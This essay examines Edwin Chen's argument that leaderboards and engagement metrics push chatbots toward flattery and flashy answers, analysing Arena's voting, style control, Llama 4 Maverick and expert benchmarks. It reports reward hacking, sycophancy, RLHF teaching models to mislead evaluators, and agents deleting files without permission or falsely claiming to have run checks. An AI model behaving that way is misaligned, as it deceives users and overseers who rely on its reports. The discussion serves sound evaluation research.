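# Edwin Chen's argument that AI models are optimized for engagement over truth

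## What Edwin Chen argues, and when he has said it

Edwin Chen is the founder and chief executive of Surge AI, which sells AI developers human-made data for training and testing their models. He argues that public leaderboards and usage goals push these developers to build chatbots that look impressive, flatter people and hold their attention at the expense of being right. He calls the result "slop", meaning output that catches the eye but lacks accuracy or substance. In a Lenny's Podcast interview of 7 December 2025, *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*, he said the industry was teaching its models "to chase dopamine instead of truth".

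Chen studied mathematics, computer science and linguistics at MIT, then worked as a research scientist at Google, Facebook and Twitter. He says he could never get the data he needed to train models at any of them. He started Surge in 2020, a month after OpenAI released GPT-3. The company has taken no venture capital, and its revenue passed $1 billion in 2024, with fewer than 100 employees. According to AI Engineer's *Surge AI*, a short company profile, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all buy its datasets. So Chen is criticising his own customers, and he sells a substitute for the signals he criticises.

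Surge AI's *Frontier Data for Enterprise* lists products including expert demonstrations, records of which answers people prefer, scoring guides, evaluations and training environments, which are simulated workplaces. Chen's example of an environment is a fictional startup with its own email, chat threads and code, where the servers suddenly go down and the model has to find out why and fix the problem. The reward might depend on whether software tests pass or, in a finance task, on whether one spreadsheet cell holds the correct profit figure.

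### How people's preferences reach a model

Much of Chen's argument depends on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people would probably prefer, based on their past choices. Chen compares it to writing 55 essays and having someone say which one they liked the most.

First, people see two answers to the same question and pick one. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. It gives each answer a score r, and in the usual set-up the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean even odds, a one-point lead means about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Finally, the chatbot writes large numbers of new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write the kinds that score high, usually with a penalty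 for drifting too far from the starting model.

No person needs to read the answers in that last step. The reward model learns which answers people chose, whatever their reasons were. If the people making the comparisons picked long answers more reliably than correct ones, the model will reward length.

Chen tends to treat three signals as one, though they reach a model by different paths. The first is the crowd vote, in which an unpaid, unvetted visitor to a public leaderboard chooses between two AI answers. The leaderboard he usually criticizes is Arena (called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena until 2026), which keeps the answers anonymous and turns the votes into a ranking. The second is the rating inside a chatbot, as when ChatGPT shows a user two responses and asks which is better. The third is usage figures: sessions, minutes, daily users and return visits. These measure engagement, meaning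 how much people use a product, and don't involve comparing answers.

A company can use any of these signals in two ways, which Chen distinguished on Lenny's Podcast when he explained evaluations. It can train on the signal, rewarding the model for good scores, or it can compare, say, five candidate versions and release the one that scores best. Crowd votes and in-chat ratings suit both methods, since they already have the form that RLHF needs. Usage figures describe a whole product over days or weeks, so they are more naturally used to choose between versions. The company gives two versions to different groups of users and keeps the one with the better figures. A lab could in principle reward a model directly for long conversations, but Chen has not named one that does.

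Labs can also select models by votes before release. The software developer Simon Willison described how labs could preview unreleased models anonymously on Arena, and noted that the version of Meta's Llama 4 that topped the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. This case shows a lab seeking votes, but it is weaker evidence that seeking votes makes the products people use worse, because the public got a different model.

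### The argument in five premises

Chen has never set the argument out formally. The rough outline that follows is pieced together from his interviews, and he supports some steps much better than others.

1. People who judge in a hurry reward looks. This is an observation, or at least Chen presents it as one. He says that Arena's visitors skim for two seconds without checking facts, and that Surge has seen in the data what wins: more bold text, double the emojis, triple the length, even when the answer is wrong. Surge AI made the same claim in a blog post, with an audit of 500 votes behind it. Neither gives timing data for the two seconds, which is best read as a figure of speech.

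2. Labs need a high rank for sales, and their researchers need it for promotion. Here the evidence is second-hand. Chen says that business customers ask why they should buy a model that is only number five on the leaderboard. He also says that researchers tell Surge they can only get promoted by climbing it, even though they expect the climb to make their model less accurate. He names nobody. A supplier to most of the large labs is well placed to hear such things, but an outsider can't check them.

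3. Companies judge product teams on sessions and time spent. Chen saw this for himself at social media companies. For AI labs he mixes hearsay with inference: if a chatbot ended conversations, a product manager would see an important number fall on a dashboard. In the interview that Every (2026) published, he said only that labs "may be" optimizing for a billion daily users.

4. Capable models learn to satisfy whatever their makers measure. The term for this is reward hacking, scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to track. Chen has one observation to offer, from Surge's creative-writing benchmark, where some models put a metaphor in every sentence. He infers that something in their training had been paying out points for imagery. The larger claim, that a model with a usage target would learn never to let a conversation end, is a prediction.

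5. So accuracy suffers, and effort drains away from problems such as curing cancer and ending poverty. Chen asserts the first half as a present fact, saying that the models with the best scores are often the worst, but he gave no list of models to test it against. The second half is a worry about the future, and he introduces it as one ("I'm worried that...").

Chen makes two arguments. The leaderboard argument needs premises 1 and 2, the engagement argument needs premise 3, and they share only premise 4. Evidence that crowd votes track accuracy quite well would not weaken the engagement argument, and proof that no lab sets targets for time spent would not defend Arena against the leaderboard argument.

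Premises 2 and 3 also matter more to Chen's argument than the vivid material about emojis. A bad measure does little harm until someone who controls a model starts tuning for it, and Chen's evidence that this happens is mostly what people have told him.

Premise 4 is stronger than the argument requires. Chen stresses how smart the models are, but a model doesn't have to work out how to hook people if the company selects for engagement. If the company tests two versions and keeps the one that people use longer, and that version happens to flatter them more, flattery spreads without any model having gamed the metric. Intelligence matters when the lab trains directly on engagement, because a more capable model can find shortcuts that its makers didn't foresee.

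### From news feeds to chatbots

Chen made the engagement part of this argument before ChatGPT existed. *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?* (Chen, 2022) describes how optimizing for metrics he had worked with raised the numbers each time but produced bad results. Watch time at YouTube led to needlessly long videos and clicks on racy thumbnails. Engagement at Facebook led to clickbait and put Hooters at the top of search results for restaurants in Houston. Favorites and replies at Twitter moved toxic posts to the top of the feed.

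The full essay, on Surge AI's own blog, explains the mechanism through Facebook's 2018 switch to ranking posts by the comments, likes and shares they would draw from friends and family. If you leave an angry comment on your uncle's video and he insults you back, each comment raises the metric, so the feed shows you more of the same. Chen writes that Facebook's data scientists regularly found that the experiments with the largest gains on this metric also boosted low-quality content the most.

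Chen based his remedy on search engines. Someone who asks when Barack Obama was born should find the date at the top of the results page, so needing to click is a sign that the search failed. Google and Bing therefore pay trained raters to score relevance. Chen proposed that Facebook do the same and ask raters, on a scale of one to five, how much closer a post made them feel to their friends and family. He tried it with 100 Surge raters, and Facebook scored 0.47 on a scale from −2 to +2. Facebook could then use the score as a company goal, to choose which algorithm to launch, or to train the ranking model. He later said that bad signals get into chatbots by the same routes.

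Chen is also franker in the essay than in the later interviews about the choice between ordinary users and trained raters. He reports working on systems where his team deliberately made recommendations worse and satisfaction in user surveys went up, because only certain kinds of people answer surveys. But he concedes that paid raters may not match the people who use the product, and calls the choice a trade-off between bias and variance. That concession applies just as much to expert judging of chatbots, where people chosen and paid for their skill in a subject compare answers and have time to check them.

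The leaderboard half of the argument became prominent in December 2025. Surge published *LMArena is a cancer on AI* on 1 December. Plushcap, an index of company blogs, credits the post to the "Surge AI Research Team", so its wording should not be attributed to Chen, though he repeated several of its points on Lenny's Podcast six days later, including the comparison with supermarket tabloids. The post is almost entirely about crowd votes, and it uses the phrase "engagement metrics" for the votes themselves, an example of the blurring described above. On Lenny's Podcast, Chen also discussed time spent, number of conversations and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. His example of sycophancy was ChatGPT. He was also a guest on the podcast *Unsupervised Learning* on 15 December.

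Chen returned to these arguments on *AI & I*, a podcast from the media company Every, on 24 June 2026. By then engagement was his main point and Arena a supporting example. The host, Dan Shipper, said he didn't see the problem in ChatGPT or Claude. His theory was that social media feeds learn from what people can't help looking at, while chatbots work from what people say they want. Chen answered with two anecdotes. He had asked a model, which he declined to name, what to do in Tokyo, and its reply ended by offering "one weird trick that locals do to stay warm". Someone else at Surge had asked how to fix a refrigerator and got a teaser about secrets involving mice and rats.

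These do look like clickbait, but they don't show that anyone set a target for session length. A model could pick up the habit from text on the web, or from raters who liked being offered a next step.

### What changed by June 2026

Chen's favourite example, which he told differently in the two interviews, is about asking Claude, Anthropic's model, to help with an email. In December he said he went through 30 versions in 30 minutes and ended up with a perfect message that hadn't mattered in the first place. He asked whether you would want a model that agrees there are 20 more ways to improve the email or one that tells you to send it and get on with your day. The second kind of model was hypothetical at that point. In June he described about 20 rounds and added that he had since tried a newer Claude model, which replied after perhaps three turns, "Stop. We're done. Just go ahead and ship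 this email."

Both versions of the story are weak evidence, because a model that simply complies with each request for another draft will produce 30 drafts without any engagement target. Chen had also told Lenny's Podcast that Anthropic was the lab whose principles impressed him most, so the model in his December anecdote came from the company he trusted. The sequel is more useful because it counts against any claim that commercial pressure forces every lab the same way, since at least one lab had released a model that would cut a session short. Chen seems to accept this. He told Shipper that the choice belongs to the people in charge of each product, and that it is harder because they can easily count sessions but not improvements to someone's life.

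His forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can match people at most intellectual work, moved much further. In December he said it was "closer to a decade or decades away". He expected models to automate 80% of an average senior software engineer's job within a year or two, but thought 90% would take a few more years and 99% a few more after that. In June he could see AGI arriving within five years, if that meant automating the average engineer's work, publishing increasingly novel research in major journals, or winning a Fields Medal or a Nobel Prize.

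Part of that shift probably comes from a change in definition. Automating the average engineer's work is a looser standard than the string of nines he had in mind in December, and his December timetable already put 90% only several years off. But he had plainly also seen things that surprised him. He spoke at length about an OpenAI model that had just disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, using techniques from algebraic geometry that he wouldn't have expected for such a problem.

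This fits poorly with the fifth premise. In December the host of Lenny's Podcast summed up Chen's view as AGI being slowed down by the wrong objectives, and Chen agreed. By June he expected AGI sooner, and his leading example of progress came from the company whose chatbot he had singled out for flattering users. A lab can chase daily users and do serious mathematics at the same time, so the claim that one crowds out the other looks weaker, though the worry about engagement remains. Chen relied on that claim much less in June, and spoke mainly of AI becoming another form of social media, addictive without helping anyone.

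## How crowd-voted leaderboards score models and how labs tune for them

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. From these votes Arena calculates a Bradley–Terry rating R for each model, a score fitted so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one beats the other:

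P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead should win 91% of the time. Reward models in RLHF use the same formula for win probability but in different units, with one point of reward corresponding to about 174 points on Arena.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* how Arena calculates its ratings. Arena records each battle as a row of data, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right, 0 for every other model, and the result. A logistic regression then picks the ratings that make the recorded results most likely. Arena can compare two models that haven't been in a battle together through opponents they share.

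The rows show which model won, but not why or whether its answer was true. An invented example shows how much that can matter. Plain model X answers correctly 90% of the time and flashy model Y 70%, and their mistakes are independent. Some voters check facts, choosing the correct answer when only one is correct and otherwise splitting evenly. Only X is right 27% of the time, only Y is right 7% of the time, and the checkers split the other 66%, so X wins 27 + 33 = 60% of their votes. The other voters skim, and they like Y's presentation so much that they choose X only 30% of the time.

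If 20% of voters check, X wins 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36% of all votes and trails by about 100 points, despite making a third as many mistakes. X leads only if more than two thirds of voters check. Collecting more votes from the same mix of people would only measure the 100-point deficit more precisely. But the result is sensitive to the 30%, which is made up. If skimmers chose X 45% of the time, X would lead if more than a third of voters checked.

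### Style control

Arena's main answer to this problem is style control, a statistical correction for the effect of length and formatting on votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced it on 28 August 2024, when the research group LMSYS still ran the leaderboard. The first version added four features to the regression: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, the regression uses the difference between the two answers divided by their sum, so 500 tokens (word fragments) against 520 is a small difference, while 20 against 40 is a big one. Each feature gets its own coefficient, just as each model does. A model's corrected rating estimates how it would do against answers of the same length and formatting.

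Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect, followed by formatting. The correction moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Fifteen months before Surge AI's post complained that an answer's appearance wins votes, Arena had published evidence of it. A later Arena post, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emojis and to how positive or negative an answer sounds.

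It's unclear exactly when the correction became the default. It must have been by 26 August 2025, because Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for that day says the search leaderboard would default to ordinary Bradley–Terry while Arena studied how style affects search. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists style control as the text leaderboard's default view in October 2026.

Surge AI argued that Arena is easy to game because it relies on unpaid volunteers from the open internet who have no incentive to be thoughtful, and that no correction can fix this structural problem. To test this claim with the invented example, suppose that style control works perfectly and removes Y's whole style advantage, so that skimmers split evenly.

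| Voters who check | X's lead, raw votes | X's lead, style advantage removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −147 | 0 |
| 20% | −100 | +14 |
| 50% | −35 | +35 |
| 100% | +70 | +70 |

With 20% checking, X now wins 52% of votes and leads by about 14 points. The correction puts the two models in the right order, so Surge is wrong if it means that nothing can be patched. But X would lead by 70 points if everyone checked. The skimmers' votes are now random, and they dilute the votes of the people who checked. Sampling error can also hide a 14-point lead until both models have thousands of votes.

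Style control can only correct for features that somebody has thought to count, and the original four don't include a confident tone or invented statistics. It can also overcorrect. The regression separates the effect of style from that of the model by comparing a model's longer answers with its shorter ones, but some answers are longer because they contain more useful information. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better, and they call their analysis observational for this reason.

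Arena already had some quality control when Surge wrote in its December 2025 post that it had none. According to Arena, by July it was removing about 10% of votes as repeats of very common prompts and just under 4% because users had tried to make the models reveal their identity. In September it began removing voters with statistically anomalous patterns. These filters probably do little about skimming, because someone who reliably picks the longer answer isn't voting at random, and if most voters skim, the pattern isn't anomalous.

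*Style Over Substance* (2025) tested an approach close to asking Arena voters to judge accuracy separately. It first found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy on its own scale then considerably improved AI models' judgments, but did not significantly improve crowd-sourced ones. This result supports Surge's view of volunteers better than the evidence about formatting does.

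### Llama 4 Maverick

Style control changes the ranking but not the votes, and a lab can still tune a model to win votes. Meta did this with Llama 4 Maverick, which it launched in April 2025 with an Arena score of 1417, second place overall. That score came from "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

Meta's launch announcement described the high-scoring model as an experimental chat version. A spokesperson said afterwards that the company tries many custom variants and that this chat-optimized one also performed well on Arena. Arena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". Arena publicly released more than 2,000 of the battles and tightened its policies.

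A 30-place gap between two versions of one model is strong evidence that tuning for the crowd works. The ranks don't show whether the chat version also made more factual mistakes, which Chen would need to establish. Still, the case supports his second premise without relying on what he says researchers tell him about promotions. Arena itself has told visitors that their votes have changed how labs train models and which ones they release.

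*From Lists to Emojis* reports that when less than 1% of the preference data favored a particular format, the reward model trained on that data became significantly biased towards that format. A lab that includes crowd votes in its training data may therefore end up with a model that uses more bold text and emojis than the lab intended.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined how labs use private tests on Arena. They combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025, with 5,800 battles they scraped from the live site. Both lead authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. The paper discloses this and says the work began when Cohere's team noticed that one of its models seemed to be getting fewer battles than competitors' models.

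The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon in the scraped battles from January to March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. Labs didn't have to publish the scores of variants they decided not to release.

When a lab tests many variants of a model and publishes only the best score, that score is inflated, even if the variants are identical. Suppose a lab enters 27 copies of one model, each with a margin of error of ±20 points. On average, the highest-scoring copy will score about 20 points above the model's true rating, whereas a single copy is as likely to score too low as too high. Real variants also differ in how much voters like them, so the lab also gains by choosing the most popular one.

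Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of a Cohere model on Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper also reports a simulation but gives inconsistent results for it, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

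Arena replied that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. Arena seems right that luck is worth much less than 100 points for a model with thousands of votes. But the overlap doesn't answer the objection, because a lab that publishes only its best score benefits from luck within the margin of error.

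Fresh votes remove that luck, but labs still gain from choosing the variant that voters like most. Arena doesn't think fresh votes should remove that gain, since it says a good benchmark is meant to help labs find their best models. Arena and Chen disagree about what "best" means. If voters reward flashy errors, even a perfectly fair contest with unlimited votes will help labs find the variant whose flashy errors appeal most to voters.

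On fairness, Arena said that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, that this policy had been public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. Arena promised clearer rules, and in September 2025 it began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until the models had received enough votes after release. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit each provider to, for example, three variants at a time, but Arena's announced plans included neither change.

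The two sides also disagreed about who gets the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of it, and fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its battles. The dispute is mostly about definitions, because Arena's figure includes models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, which the paper puts in a separate category with 29.7%. The paper's two categories add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

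To test how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. The often-quoted 112% gain is the relative increase from the first figure to the last. Arena responded that the experiment couldn't support a claim about gains on the live leaderboard, because Arena-Hard uses no human votes.

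That was a fair objection in 2025, although Arena-Hard's rankings of models closely match the live ones. Arena has since produced more direct evidence, at least for images. In October 2026 it reported training image generators on 5 million of its votes combined with scores from explicit criteria. The training lifted one of them, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard.

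The experiment gives much less support to the idea that tuning for Arena makes models less accurate. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the copy with no Arena data scored 66.5%, the copy with some scored 64.4%, and the copy with the most scored 65.9%. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains don't carry over to other tasks. That seems right, but it doesn't mean the models got worse at those tasks.

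### Do fresh prompts prevent gaming?

Arena also argues that its test is hard to game because real users keep bringing new prompts, so labs can't memorize the answers in advance. Singh and colleagues checked this with 197,217 prompts that reached Cohere through Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates within each month cut the total by about 20% on average. Only 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

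Most prompts are new, so memorization can't explain much of a high score. But a lab that has learned that voters like long answers can train its model to give a long answer to any prompt. New prompts don't counter that kind of tuning unless voters' tastes change too.

### Arena's measures beyond votes

In July 2026, Arena added a factuality ranking and acknowledged that checking claims by hand is slow, so votes may not always reflect whether an answer is correct. Its system extracts the checkable claims from both answers, has AI search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and gives the win to the answer with the higher average. An answer without checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats one whose claims are false overall. The combined ranking weights this result at 25% and the crowd vote at 75%.

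By then Arena had checked more than 2 million claims, and 87% of those in ordinary text battles were true. Across models, it found a weak positive correlation between winning votes and being factual. This is probably the best test so far of Chen's statement that the models with the best scores are often the worst. If that were a general rule, the correlation would be negative. But the correlation is weak enough that a high crowd rating is a poor guide to whether a model gets its facts right, which is a problem for a leaderboard that labs and their customers use to judge quality.

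The results by company are awkward for Chen's argument. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT was his example of sycophancy, was the only provider whose flagship models had become steadily more factual as they became more popular. Models from Anthropic, the lab whose principles he admired most, stayed level or fell when factuality counted for more. However, a model can be truthful about checkable facts and still flatter people.

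Arena hasn't made the new ranking the default, so visitors have to select it in the filters. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defends the modest weight it gives factuality on the grounds that the fact-checking is very pedantic and that a model could get a perfect score by never claiming anything. Those are good reasons not to rank models on factuality alone, but they don't explain why the standard ranking should give it no weight.

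For agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line, Arena has moved further from votes. The Agent Arena leaderboard, which it launched in June 2026, assigns models to users' sessions at random and compares what happens. Arena started with five measures:

- whether the user marks the task as a success
- whether praise outnumbers complaints
- whether the agent fixes a mistake when the user corrects it
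- how quickly it recovers from a failed command
- whether it calls a tool that doesn't exist, which Arena calls "tool hallucination" and which has nothing to do with false statements of fact

The first three still depend on the user's opinion. That opinion is probably more reliable than a vote between two chat answers, because someone who has asked for a working program will often notice when it doesn't run. It is less reliable for a research summary with a wrong figure in it. Arena has also had to repair its measures. Until September 2026, the correction score rewarded agents for fixing mistakes but not for avoiding them.

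The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on 8 October 2026, comes closer to testing Chen's worry about models that look right without being right. It compares 27 models over 90,000 real agent sessions and counts failures such as unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have finished a task. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. Arena found that newer generations did better, but that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run. A user who votes on the final message could easily reward a false claim like that.

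In December Arena added a safety ranking that doesn't use votes. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and ran each one five times on 15 open-weight models, with other AI models judging the results. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for the most cautious to 44.2% for the least.

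## Surge AI's evidence against crowd votes and its expert-judged alternative

Surge AI's main evidence that Arena's voters reward bad answers is its own audit of 500 votes, in which it disagreed with 52% of them. In one of the two examples it published, the winning answer placed a line of Dorothy's in *The Wizard of Oz* at her first sight of the Emerald City. The losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz.

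In the other example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches (π × 4.5²), while the rectangular pan has an area of 117. If the pans are equally deep, a recipe that fills the rectangular one makes nearly twice as much batter as the round one can hold.

The voters were plainly wrong both times, but two examples don't show how often that happens or that the job needs experts. In January 2026, a commenter on *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, a Hacker News thread posted by jumploops, pointed out that anyone could settle the first question by watching half an hour of the film and the second with some craft paper. These voters needed patience more than expertise, and a company could pay ordinary people to take their time.

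### How much the 52% shows

Surge AI measured disagreement but put its result under the heading "52% Wrong". In the post, Surge doesn't say how it chose the 500 votes, how many people judged each one, or whether the judges already knew which answer had won. It also doesn't give a rule for ties or report how often the judges agreed with one another.

Those details matter because the figure is extreme. If voters and judges always pick a winner, a coin flip will disagree with a judge half the time. For a random sample of 500 votes, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so Surge's result looks the same as coin flipping. Taken at face value, it means that crowd votes carry almost no information about quality as Surge sees it, which is a much stronger claim than that many voters skim.

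Ties could make the 52% disagreement less striking. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a dataset of votes like these, counts a tie as 0.5, halfway between a loss and a win. Suppose a quarter of the 500 votes were ties and Surge's judges always chose a winner. All 125 ties would count as disagreements, leaving 135 disagreements among the other 375 votes. The crowd would then have agreed with Surge in 64% of the votes where it chose a winner. If the judges could also call ties, and everyone used the three options equally often, random voting would produce 67% disagreement, so 52% would be clearly better than chance.

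The researchers behind Arena had published more favorable figures early in the site's history. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students recheck a sample of votes, spending three to five minutes on each comparison and looking up facts. These experts agreed with the crowd 72% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, the same problem that Surge describes on a much larger scale.

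Their test was easy, though, because it matched GPT-4 Turbo against two clearly weaker models, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the better answer was often obvious. Leading models were much closer in quality by the time of Surge's audit, and experts would probably have agreed less often too. Even in the easy test, two careful people disagreed on 10% to 20% of comparisons, so some of Surge's 52% must be ordinary difference of opinion.

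Some of it may not involve mistakes. Another commenter in jumploops's thread noted that Arena asks voters which answer best fits their needs, and that someone might need entertainment or help winning an argument. Arena, then called LMArena, described human preferences as "subjective, diverse, and complex". That is a reasonable defense of votes on poems but a poor one for votes on factual questions, such as the one about the cake pan.

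Many votes together can identify the better model even when each vote is only slightly more reliable than chance. If each voter has a 55% chance of siding with the better model, and voters err independently, the better model will almost always be ahead after 1,000 votes. If the chance is 48%, the worse model will be ahead about nine times in ten. Surge's audit is described too loosely to show whether the crowd's figure is above or below 50%. Comparing whole rankings gives a better idea, and Surge has since published one judged by experts.

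### Hemingway-bench

Hemingway-bench, which Surge AI launched in early 2026, ranks models on creative, business and everyday writing. Surge AI recruited the judges from its own platform. They include professional screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors, and all had strong records on hundreds of earlier tasks. The prompts include everyday requests, such as a bedtime story or an email to a landlord, and deliberately hard ones, such as an imitation of 1950s Beat poetry.

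For each prompt, a judge reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, scores each overall, and rates eight qualities, including truthfulness, coherence, verbosity and whether the model understood what the person really wanted. The launch ranking used more than 5,000 of these comparisons. Scoring truthfulness separately makes it harder for a judge to overlook an error in an appealing answer. However, neither the launch post nor the audit gives a general rate of agreement among the judges.

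Surge also criticizes automated grading. EQ-Bench, another creative-writing leaderboard, uses an AI model to score the writing, and Surge AI found that this grader agreed with expert writers "as little as" 43% of the time. That wording suggests 43% was the worst of several results, not an average. Surge published one of the disagreements in full, and it is more persuasive than the percentage.

A user asked for a short story about going from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Kimi K2, a Chinese model then second on EQ-Bench, began by comparing time to "a hound circling a tree, nose to bark, tail to the past". The expert counted four metaphors in the first five sentences and also objected that the story continued for years past college, to a law degree and an ex-wife. Several judges unanimously preferred a plainer story by Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

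EQ-Bench's grader rated Kimi's story higher on seven of nine criteria, including coherence and following instructions. It marked the story down for verbosity and "poetic overload", but those penalties were small compared with the points it gave for originality, atmosphere and writing quality.

Chen's explanation is reward hacking. A grader that treats imagery as a sign of good writing may keep adding points for metaphors after the first good one, even when the tenth ruins the paragraph. A model trained on those scores learns to use more imagery than any reader wants. The example shows that an automated grader can reward this habit, but not that Kimi's developer trained on one. Later Kimi models did much better with Surge's experts. In August 2026, K2 ranked 33rd, K2.5 22nd, K2.6 16th and K3 joint fourth.

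If a lab relied on a measure like this, its scores could rise while its models got worse. Chen says something similar happened at one lab, whose models deteriorated for 6 to 12 months before anyone there noticed. This unverified report from a supplier is plausible for qualities such as prose style, which math and coding tests would miss. But it can't establish that crowd votes caused the decline or that other labs have the same problem.

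### Where experts and the crowd agree

Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*, in the copy from 10 August 2026, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first of 35 models and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 34th. Arena (2026) ranked 425 models on creative writing as of 22 November. Ten models can be matched fairly closely across the two lists.

| Model | Surge AI's experts, August (of 35) | Arena's crowd, November (of 425) |
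|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 145 |
| Qwen3 Max | 31 | 126 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 32 | 96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34 | 237 |

Only the order within each column can be compared, because Arena's list is much longer and includes newer models. The two orders are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship). Both groups put Fable 5 first, Maverick last, and all six of the Claude and Gemini models above the other four.

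This would be hard to explain if crowd votes on writing were no better than random by expert standards. The comparison does favor the crowd somewhat, since Arena's ratings probably include style control, whereas Surge audited raw votes. Some models also ran at different reasoning settings on the two sites, and Surge's list covers business and everyday writing as well as fiction.

The agreement is also weaker among the best models, where customers most need help. For the top six alone, the correlation falls to about 0.54. Some of that drop is noise, since Surge's margins of error for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 all overlap. Experts also disagree about the best model. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5's 43-point lead over second place means they would prefer its answer to the second-place model's only about 56% of the time.

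Surge's experts and the crowd differ most clearly on Gemini 3 Flash, which the experts rated level with Gemini 3 Pro and the crowd ranked 21 places lower. The crowd also preferred Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning to GPT-5.2, while the experts slightly preferred GPT-5.2. The experts complained that Grok overdoes tropes and pop-culture references, which fits Chen's view that crowds like flashy prose.

Kimi K2's Arena rankings don't fit Chen's claim to Every that the site's voters are captivated by "a flashy metaphor, not understated prose". Three versions of the model ranked 130th, 150th and 164th, all far below Gemini 3 Flash. In this case the voters agreed with Surge's experts, while the automated grader overrated the model's metaphors.

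### Are experts immune?

Chen himself gave a reason to doubt expert judgment. He told Every about a story that had just won a "semi-prestigious literary prize", which he thought was the Commonwealth Prize. He considered the story clearly AI-generated and said it had a metaphor in every sentence. He meant to show that models still overuse metaphors. But literary prize judges are supposed to know good prose, and if he is right about the story, they rewarded the flaw that he blames on hasty amateurs.

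Paid evaluators with a few minutes to check each answer can also miss errors, even when they know the subject. Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using paid evaluators with relevant experience and time limits of 3 to 10 minutes. RLHF made a model's answers more convincing without making them correct more often. The evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems.

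Surge AI's judges may do better if they spend as long on each comparison as the company advertises ("Hours, Not Seconds"). They don't seem to pick the longer answer automatically, since the shorter one won four of the six comparisons that Surge published in full. They also didn't mark answers down simply for using metaphors, since one winner, by Kimi K2.5, used a lot of figurative language and ended with milk that "tastes like applause". But Surge chose those examples, and six are too few to rule out a bias across thousands of comparisons.

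Surge could measure such a bias by applying style control to its experts' judgments. Publishing the results would show how much less style influences its experts than crowd voters. Reporting how often two experts independently pick the same answer would also help.

### What each company sells

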